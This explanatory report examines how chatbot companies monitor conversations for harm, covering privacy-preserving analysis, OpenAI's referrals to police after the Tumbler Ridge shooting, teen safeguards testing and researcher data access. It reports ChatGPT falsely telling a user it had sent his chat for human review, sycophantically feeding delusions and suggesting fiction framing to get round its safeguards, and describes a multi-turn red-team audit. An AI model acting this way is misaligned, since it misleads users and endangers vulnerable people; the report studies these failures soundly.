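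Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania set up to favour the adversary. With Claude models and ε = 25, only 48% of the diseases the adversary named were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, this rose to 65% with Claude and 100% with Qwen. The noise reduced the leaks in this test, but the formal guarantee is almost worthless at these settings, since even ε = 25 allows one conversation to make an outcome up to 72 billion times more likely.

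Another limitation is that Urania's published privacy guarantee (ε) covers each conversation separately, so it is much weaker for someone who returns to the same crisis in 50 conversations.

Google has since used Urania with much stronger privacy protection. Tucker-Ray and colleagues analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini, Google's chatbot, and kept the total ε at or below 0.04. They still obtained about 800 clusters, which suggests that strict privacy is practical for describing common uses. But they left out clusters of fewer than 50 conversations and any conversation that did not fit their categories, and an unfamiliar harm would be most likely to appear in that excluded data.

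### How privacy rules hide rare harms

Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking their medication in one conversation out of every 20,000. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about five such cases, and a minimum cluster size of 25 would hide them. A sample of two million would contain about 100 and would cost less than $1,000 to analyse at Clio's 2024 prices. Larger samples can reveal some rare harms, but only if the clustering algorithm groups the cases together. If it scatters them among thousands of ordinary questions about side effects, the cluster descriptions will probably mention only side effects.

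The loss is easy to overlook because a report can omit many small clusters and still cover nearly all the conversations. In Mehta's experiment, the minimum cluster size removed 22 of the 54 clusters (41%), but those held only about 7% of the planted strings.

Requiring a minimum number of accounts can also hide the heaviest users. Someone who has 300 conversations a month with a chatbot they believe is conscious counts as one account. In the OpenAI and MIT study of ChatGPT, emotional signals appeared regularly only among a small share of users. If such a user's conversations resemble nobody else's, Clio will drop those conversations, however many there are.

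Differentially private systems have similar trouble with combinations of traits. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several of these systems, notes that existing methods mostly publish a separate noisy count for each trait. A company might learn how many of its users are teenagers and how many discuss self-harm, but not how many teenagers discuss self-harm.

If the company already suspects a particular harm, it can run a classifier first and cluster only the flagged conversations. A harm that makes up 0.005% of all conversations might make up 5% of the flagged ones, enough for a cluster of its own. This doesn't help with harms that nobody suspects, which were the main reason for building Clio. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious events and cannot prove that a harm is absent.

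Anthropic's own safety investigations avoid the problem by relaxing the privacy rules. They have no minimum cluster size and no final audit of the descriptions, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. For outside researchers, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially after the Imperial College test. This will better protect the people in the data but leave rare harms visible mainly to the company's own staff.

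## When monitoring leads to human review, alerts or police reports

Staff who can trace a conversation to an account can also act on it. A company can use the same classifier to count people in danger and to find them. Its software needs account identifiers for counting only to avoid counting anyone twice, and can then discard them. If the company wants to intervene, it has to keep the identifier with the classifier's flag and show both to a person.

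### From a flag to a referral

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that a former manager ruined his life, then asks when the office car park is usually empty. He may be planning an assault, or he may want to collect his belongings without meeting anyone. If OpenAI's automated tools flag the conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context, along with any relevant pattern in the man's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate the case. OpenAI may also close a banned user's other accounts, and users can appeal. It escalates only cases that may involve serious real-world harm, which investigators assess using structured criteria.

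OpenAI may then tell someone else, depending on who is at risk:

| Action | Condition | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to a parent | A teenager with a linked account shows possible signs of acute distress | Only what the parent needs to support the teenager's safety |
| Alert to a trusted contact | An adult who named a contact in advance discusses self-harm in a way that raises serious concern | That self-harm came up, with no details of the chat |
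| Referral to police | A conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people | Information about the user, which may include their messages |

The alert for adults began in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the chosen person must accept an invitation before the feature works. When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, usually aiming to do so within an hour. Outsiders can check whether reviewers meet that target only by staging a crisis on a test account, as testers have done with the parental alerts. The feature is voluntary and does nothing for people who have nobody to name, who may be among those most at risk.

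OpenAI's policy on referring cases to police has become firmer. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others, and that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many users were angry to learn that the company scanned their chats. By April 2026, OpenAI had dropped the word "may" and no longer expected users to state a target, means and time before it referred them. By then, there had been a mass shooting in Canada after the company decided against a referral.

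### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reported ten days later that OpenAI had closed an account linked to her in June 2025.

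OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it. The company considered telling the police but decided the activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI said it tries to avoid referring too many people to the police because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

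Accounts of the internal discussion differ. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The people suing OpenAI allege that two reviewers considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. No court has ruled on the allegation. If it is true, the detection system and the human review both worked, and the failure was in the final decision.

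The word "imminent" may also have been part of the problem. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so even a correct prediction of the attack might not have met the threshold. The ban didn't end her use of ChatGPT, because she had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI for talks on 24 February. Evan Solomon, the artificial intelligence minister, said afterwards that he was disappointed to hear no substantial new safety measures (Bloomberg Law, *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to him that the company had already loosened its referral criteria and would report the same account if it found it today. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection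 of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

Solomon then asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon said the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him this work was under way. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

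Canada's government has since proposed Bill C-34, which covers social media and chatbots and would require chatbot companies to intervene in crisis situations. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's client note *Bill C-34*, these companies would also have to describe any procedures for reporting serious risks to police and publish how often they make such reports. The bill was not yet law in late September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants federal law to go further and set one compulsory reporting threshold for all AI companies.

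The province sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. By November, there were 41 lawsuits over the shooting, and OpenAI had asked a federal judge to dismiss them all (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

Some of the criticism concerns what ChatGPT wrote, not the decision whether to call the police. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) cites a *Mother Jones* report that the chatbot described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. It reportedly also told Van Rootselaar that she could get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. Better blocking might have prevented those replies.

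### Missed attacks and false alarms

To judge OpenAI's old reporting threshold fairly, we would need to know how many similar accounts it had closed without any violence following. OpenAI's letter now supports the view that it should have reported this account, but we know about the account because its owner went on to kill people. If there were 20 similar accounts, reporting them all would have been an easy choice, but if there were 20,000, police would have had to investigate thousands of harmless people to reach one attacker. The reassessment that Solomon requested could provide part of the actual count if OpenAI published the results.

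Because such attacks are so rare, most flags will concern harmless people even if the classifier is very accurate. Human reviewers catch some of these errors, but they too see only the text. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist working out a murder plot from someone planning a murder. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, he thinks only patterns of behaviour over several sessions can reveal a credible threat. Looking for such patterns would mean storing more of each user's history and showing reviewers more of it.

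OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It has over a billion weekly users, so this is roughly one referral for every five million of them. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Readers therefore can't tell from this number whether the threshold for referral is too high or too low.

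OpenAI said that its referrals were disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and banned him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

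This may have prevented a murder or put an innocent man in jail. If the lawyer is right, the missing replies could help investigators tell which. They might show that the two were writing a story, or that the chatbot itself had proposed the plan.

A missed massacre is far worse than an unnecessary police visit, so it is worth accepting many false alarms for each attack prevented. But a referral prevents an attack only if the police can act on it usefully. In Tumbler Ridge, police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. According to *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía*, an opinion article in Diario Las Américas, police had once removed guns from the home and later returned them to their legal owner. The origin of the main weapon used at the school remains unknown. A report from OpenAI might have led the police to take the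 earlier warnings more seriously, but nobody can know whether it would have stopped the shooting.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not yet committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans or the outcomes of its referrals to police. The most useful addition would be the share of referrals that police considered credible after investigating, since OpenAI can't learn this from its own logs.

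### Health data, deleted chats and courts

People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, diagnoses and medication. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, which companies may process only under listed exceptions. The EU's highest court has extended this protection to sensitive facts that someone could infer from other data. A classifier's label, such as "possible suicidal intent", is therefore probably health data even when the label is wrong.

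None of the exceptions clearly covers scanning everyone's chats. Users can explicitly consent to a feature such as Trusted Contact, but consent to general monitoring is harder to obtain and easy to refuse. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. Another exception covers substantial public interests but requires a basis in EU or national law. These limits have affected products before. When Facebook expanded its automated detection of suicidal posts in 2017, it left out the EU.

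Aggregate monitoring only partly avoids the problem, because the company has to process individual conversations to calculate a rate, even if the published rate contains no personal data.

Stored conversations also become available for other purposes, such as litigation. OpenAI normally removes chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. In May 2025, a US judge in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

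The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a more senior judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers were looking for evidence of copying, not information about users' mental health. But a combination of ordinary details may still reveal who someone is, as with Clio's descriptions. The users were not parties to the case, and most had no practical way to object.

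Governments can request chats too. Under the policy that OpenAI (2026) applies to such requests, US authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of conversations, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and an earlier report show that the number of requests is rising:

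| Government requests received | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Other account information | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency disclosure | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. These figures exclude referrals OpenAI makes on its own initiative. It made more than 200 of these in the third quarter of 2026, exceeding the number of content requests it received in the first half of that year.

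Keeping chat data for a long time would help studies that link chats to hospital records. A company could limit the privacy risk by keeping only each chat's label, date and model version. But even a label can reveal a person's illness, and without the conversation nobody could later check whether the label was right.

### Whether people hold back

If users expect someone to read their chats, they may stop confiding in the chatbot. Some experimental evidence for this predates ChatGPT. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people talk about themselves to a virtual interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that it was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing personal information and showed sadness more openly.

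Surveillance can also affect what people read. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. His study had no randomly assigned comparison group, so other events may have contributed to the drop.

Neither study tested what people tell a modern chatbot after learning that its maker may call the police. Many people confide in chatbots because no human is listening, so the interview experiment is the closer match. A company could measure the effect by showing randomly chosen users a clear notice about human review and comparing how often they and other users mention distress. The result would also help in interpreting published rates, because if the notice made people hide suicidal thoughts, the measured prevalence would fall even though nobody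 was safer.

### Conversations that companies cannot review

Some conversations can't be reviewed by a company's staff, however low it sets its threshold for review. Business customers can sign zero-retention contracts, under which the model's provider does not store their prompts or the replies. The provider can still run a classifier while it processes a message and block it, but its staff have no stored conversation to review later. The business that built the app may keep its own logs, in which case that business becomes responsible for monitoring.

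Technical design can have the same effect. A model that runs entirely on a phone doesn't have to send the conversation to anyone. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the phone, processes them on servers built so that Apple's staff cannot see the data. Software in such systems can still offer a crisis line, but the company can't read the chat, warn a relative or call the police unless the device sends a report.

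Open-weight models are the hardest to monitor, partly because someone who runs one on their own computer can remove any safety software that came with it. Strict monitoring of popular chatbots could push some users towards these models. People planning violence have an obvious reason to switch. People in despair may also switch if they fear a police visit, and their new model may handle a crisis less well. Nobody knows how many people would switch. Monitoring can still help, since many people will keep using the familiar apps.

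### The dispute over a duty to warn

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a legal duty to act on its reviewers' concerns. He cites a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people threatened by their patients, and says ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. McIntyre reports that OpenAI also claims constitutional free-speech protection for conversations with chatbots. That argument seems more relevant to what ChatGPT wrote than to whether staff should have called the police.

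Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks current law does not recognise the same "special relationship" between a chatbot and its user as between a therapist and a patient. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University adds that therapists train to assess threats and answer to strict professional standards, while AI companies do neither. That difference is a good reason to doubt the companies' judgment, but a weaker reason to leave them without a legal duty, because OpenAI's staff already make these assessments and the company can hire people qualified to make them.

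The civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. Sharma also warns that biased classifiers could flag members of minority groups more often. Supporters of a legal duty to monitor can reply that OpenAI already scans conversations using its own criteria, so a duty could bring existing surveillance under public rules rather than introduce new surveillance. But if the law requires scanning, users can no longer avoid it by choosing a company that promises not to scan.

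The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, reposted by a Canadian civil-liberties group, predicts that vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will make chatbot companies overcautious. If a company faces a large fine for missing a threat and none for a false report, it has a strong incentive to refer doubtful cases. A law could reduce this pressure by protecting companies that follow a reasonable procedure, even if they misjudge a particular user.

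A duty that applied only to threats a company had found would create the incentive to under-detect that Stein and colleagues warned about. US law on child sexual abuse material has the same weakness because it requires companies to report the material they find but not to search for it. OpenAI still made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. But software can recognise known images by matching them against a database, and it has no equivalent way to recognise a person's intentions.

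In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, the cybersecurity expert David Bruno (2026) takes a middle position. He writes that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm police and threaten privacy, but that a secret threshold leaves the public unable to tell whether the system works. Others propose an independent body that would set reporting procedures and assess threats without revealing users' identities. This body could apply one standard to every company and learn from the outcomes, although it would give another organisation access to private chats.

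The case for a narrow duty to report serious threats that staff have already found is stronger than the case for requiring every company to search for them. But the effect of such a duty would depend heavily on how the law worded the threshold for reporting. OpenAI maintains that the account it closed in June 2025 showed no credible and imminent planning, so a law with the same test might not have changed its decision about reporting.

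## What outsiders can learn with and without the developer's data

An outsider would have to read the conversations and the reviewers' notes to judge OpenAI's claim about that account. Few people outside a company see such records. Researchers have instead used accounts they opened themselves or chat histories that users gave them.

### Test accounts

Anyone can open an account, pretend to be a user in trouble and record what the chatbot does. Testers write the user's messages themselves, so they know exactly what the user disclosed and when, whereas researchers working with real logs have to infer this.

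Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026 by the American nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports a large test of this kind. On 18 August, OpenAI introduced a set of protections, also called ChatGPT for Teens, for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute ran its tests in July and early August and repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, sending more than 4,000 prompts in total.

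The tests included 390 different prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, and the testers recorded what ChatGPT offered in reply to each.

| Replies to the 201 prompts | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
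| Offered a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 33% to 23% combines large changes in both directions. For prompts about depression, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. For suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most, it fell from 88% to 77%. The institute's clinical reviewers still judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before.

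Tom Siegel, the institute's executive director, says in Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* that ChatGPT should offer crisis resources in every case that warrants them. A chatbot could meet that standard by offering them to everyone, so the replies to milder prompts are also worth checking. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the experts thought none of those prompts needed one.

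The institute acknowledges that a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences, because the two rounds of testing took place weeks apart. It did not measure how often its raters agreed with each other. The 23% depends on the mix of prompts the institute wrote, so it doesn't measure how many real teenagers in crisis receive a hotline number.

### The missing alerts

The institute also tested the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen free accounts, linked each one to a parent's account and posed as four teenagers, two at risk of suicide or self-harm and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers made explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

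After seeing a draft of the report, OpenAI told the institute that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. OpenAI then added this delay to its help pages. In the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, an OpenAI spokesperson says most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI also said a technical issue may have delayed the messages.

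The institute checked its accounts, found that testers had linked some for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation. That answers OpenAI's objection only for the accounts linked for longer, and the institute did not say how many there were. But the delay is itself a problem for parents, because someone who links the accounts out of immediate worry about their child would probably expect the alerts to work right away.

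The institute has a different explanation, that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations. Four alerts arrived during its wider testing, all for accounts on which testers had sent hundreds of prompts over several weeks. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour. But those were paid accounts, and their parents had probably been linked for much longer, so we can't tell whether the history made the difference. Testers could find out by linking new accounts, using them only for homework for two weeks, and then disclosing a crisis.

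Even that experiment would not show why an alert failed to arrive. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent hears about it. The classifier may have missed the test conversations, a reviewer may have dismissed them (perhaps after recognising a test), or the system may have failed to send the alert. Each fault needs a different remedy, and OpenAI would have to check its records to find out which one occurred.

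The institute receives part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, but this funding does not seem to have softened its verdict of "unacceptable risk". Common Sense Media also has an interest on the other side, because it sponsored Adam's Law, the California statute whose requirements on alerts, crisis referrals and age checks were part of the tests. Readers could judge the dispute better with complete transcripts and the time at which each pair of accounts was linked.

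Test accounts can also reveal gaps in a company's published figures. OpenAI, for example, has reported the share of users who stopped soon after a break reminder. The testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions when they kept opening new chats. OpenAI's figure may therefore not cover teenagers who spend an evening moving from one chat to another.

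To count how many teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, OpenAI has to know which users are teenagers. The institute's testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, lockers and middle school. ChatGPT's replies referred to the user as a 13-year-old, but OpenAI's system never switched the accounts to the teenage version. If OpenAI counts only accounts it has identified as belonging to teenagers, its figure leaves out users like these.

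### The bare model and the finished product

Many outside tests, including the Oxford experiment with scattered warning signs, use an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. These tests are easy to automate, but they can bypass the consumer app's filters, hidden instructions and memory.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested both routes at McGill University. They had a language model play a determined user who started with an innocent question and worked towards a harmful request over up to 20 turns, in English or French. The requests covered six kinds of harm listed in Canada's Bill C-34, including encouraging children to harm themselves. Another model judged that the chatbot had fully complied in 145 of 420 conversations (35%).

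| Chatbot | Full compliance through the API | Full compliance in the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | about 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

ChatGPT's app appears much safer than its API, but the API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5. Steel and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the difference comes from the app's safeguards or its models. OpenAI could find out by testing one model with and without the safeguards.

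Meta AI's low rate is also hard to interpret because its filter blocked 87% of the conversations, mostly at the innocent opening message. A chatbot that refused every question would score 0% on this test, which doesn't measure how often Meta AI refuses ordinary users who need help.

The researchers tried each combination of chatbot, route, language and request up to three times. In 27% of the combinations, the chatbot complied on one attempt and not on another. Some of this variation came from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time, but the variation still makes a single pass weak evidence of safety. If a chatbot fails a third of the time, it has about a 30% chance of passing three tests in a row.

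Results can also go out of date quickly. When Google released a new Gemini model during the study, the team repeated the API tests. Overall compliance barely changed, from 58% to 62%. But compliance with self-harm requests fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4 of 12, while compliance with requests for help with cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

These conversations were with a persistent adversary, who behaves differently from a person in despair. The McGill team also used new accounts, whereas someone in a long delusion may have months of earlier chats that shape the replies. In tests published in November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots often handled clear mental health prompts well in brief exchanges but did much worse in longer ones. When researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis, Grok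 and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more cautious, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

Tests like these can prove that a failure is possible and help people compare products, but they are poor at finding rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one of every 10,000 conversations, testers would need about 30,000 similar conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At that rate, a service with a billion weekly users could produce such replies every day.

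### Conversations that users donate

Donated chat histories contain real conversations, including failures that a test designer might not have imagined.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in 2025 in a ChatGPT conversation of more than a million words. The conversation convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the full transcript. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes his analysis.

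After Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, it repeatedly told him that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for urgent human review. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, didn't think ChatGPT could do this, but the messages were so convincing that he asked the company, which confirmed that it couldn't. Adler could see the claim in the transcript, but he needed OpenAI's answer to know that it was false.

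Brooks had also written to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. A study of chat logs alone would have missed this correspondence. Adler found that the staff's replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, such as advice on personalisation settings.

Adler then applied classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had released with their study of emotional use. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. These percentages come from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. If the sample was random, the first figure should be within about five percentage points of the true one. The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem, because 85% would not be remarkable if the same classifier found "unwavering agreement"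 in 80% of replies to people planning a holiday.

Adler argues that OpenAI had the tools to notice what was happening but had not connected them to its other safety systems. Futurism says more cautiously that OpenAI either wasn't using the classifiers or hadn't said that it was. Outsiders can't tell which from a user's transcript, because it doesn't include the company's flags, scores or review notes. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

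*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat histories of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. One had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The Stanford-led team read samples, defined 28 user or chatbot behaviors, and had a Gemini model check every message for them.

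By this count, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Soon after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Only 69 user messages expressed suicidal thoughts, so 10% is about seven cases.

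The study also shows how much labelling can affect a result. The model's labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time on a test set of 560 messages. Two researchers then read every message the model labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal ones, a precision of 85%, but only 82 of the 133 violent ones, or 62%. Precision would probably be lower still among ordinary users, who send such messages much less often. The researchers did not search the remaining messages for cases the model missed.

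### Selection bias

People who donate their chats differ from other users, which limits what researchers can conclude from the chats. Moore and colleagues recruited through a survey that asked about harm, the Human Line Project's support group, and journalists. They left out eight logs in other languages, some that were hard to process, and those that did not appear to show delusions, so every remaining log showed signs of delusional thinking.

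Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's one million users have a delusional spiral. If 20 of them donate their logs, and so do 20 of the other 999,000 users, half of the donors will have had a spiral, compared with 0.1% of all users.

Selection can also mislead readers about causes. Moore and colleagues found that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. To learn whether this raised the risk of delusion, they would need logs from similar people who stayed well. If the chatbots flattered those people just as often, flattery alone could not explain why the others became ill. Likewise, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, but people may send romantic messages because they are already absorbed in the conversation.

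Donated chats may leave out some of the worst cases. A person who is still deluded may see no harm to report, and a bereaved family may not have the account password. Users can also delete some chats before donating the rest.

Larger collections have the same problem. Gizmodo describes a *Washington Post* analysis of archived ChatGPT conversations that found users discussing their emotions in about 10% of them. OpenAI had reported that emotional uses made up fewer than 3% of messages. Both figures could be right, because a long conversation with one emotional message counts fully in the first and hardly at all in the second. Archived chats also may not be typical of private ones.

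Researchers could reduce the bias by asking a random sample of the public to donate their chats and comparing those who agreed with those who refused. But the sample would have to be large, because at OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a sample of 10,000 ChatGPT users would include about 15 people with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Those people might also be especially likely to refuse.

### Data held by the company

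The company's records cover everyone who uses its chatbot, so studying them avoids the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. How much outsiders can learn from these records depends on who chooses the question, who runs the analysis and who can read the conversations.

Outsiders learn the least from a published total, which they can check for arithmetic errors or compare with other figures but can't recalculate. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not explaining why its October 2025 figures left out some conditions, such as substance use disorder, and for not committing to regular updates. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, adds that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

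A company can also run queries for outsiders, as Anthropic did for three research groups in 2026. This lets researchers ask questions the company might not have chosen. Anthropic still selected the data, ran the software and decided what to release. The researchers couldn't read the conversations to check Anthropic's reason for withholding one set of answers.

In a secure research environment, researchers run their own analyses on a protected computer system, and staff check the results before releasing them. National statistics offices use this arrangement for tax and health records. For a chatbot, approved researchers could draw a random sample, apply their own definition of suicidal intent and look for people the company's classifier missed. They could also follow the same users from week to week without learning their names.

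Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful events through secure repositories, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. This would be much better than relying on 19 volunteers. But if a company used its own classifier to choose the cases, researchers would also need a sample of unflagged conversations to measure what share of harmful events the classifier catches.

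Steel and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta generally do not let outsiders examine the safety systems in their consumer products, and that none publishes incident data for them. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI to share data and the results of its internal safety assessments.

### Vetted access under Article 40

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal route to company data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large".

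The researcher applies to a national regulator, usually in the country where the company has its EU base. The project must study systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against them. These risks include serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request, and the company then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would create serious security risks or expose confidential information. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

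A study of suicidal conversations would address a risk the act lists, but a chatbot may not be one of the services it covers. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information from users and spreads it to the public, which a private chat does not do. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. That is nearly three times the threshold for designation, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it.

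The scope of any designation would matter as much as the decision to designate. If it covered only web search, researchers might have no right to data about conversations in which ChatGPT never searched for anything. A chatbot built into a designated platform is easier to include. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into how X had assessed the risks of Grok. But Article 40 gives researchers no general right to study chatbot conversations, and independent analysts like Adler would not qualify unless they joined a research organisation.

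### The Social Science One error

Even researchers who receive a company's data may not know whether it is complete. In 2018, Facebook agreed to share data with academics through Social Science One, a research partnership. The dataset covered how people viewed, shared and reacted to tens of millions of web links, and the researchers understood it to include all of Facebook's U.S. users.

In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino in Italy compared the dataset with Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed content and found that the numbers did not match. Facebook then acknowledged that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not determine. It apologised and blamed a technical error. By then, researchers had spent months or years working with the data.

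Facebook had added random noise to the data to protect privacy, and statisticians had developed ways to correct for it. Those corrections could not make up for users who were missing altogether. A larger sample would not have helped either, because the missing users differed from the others in their interest in politics, which was one of the things researchers wanted to study.

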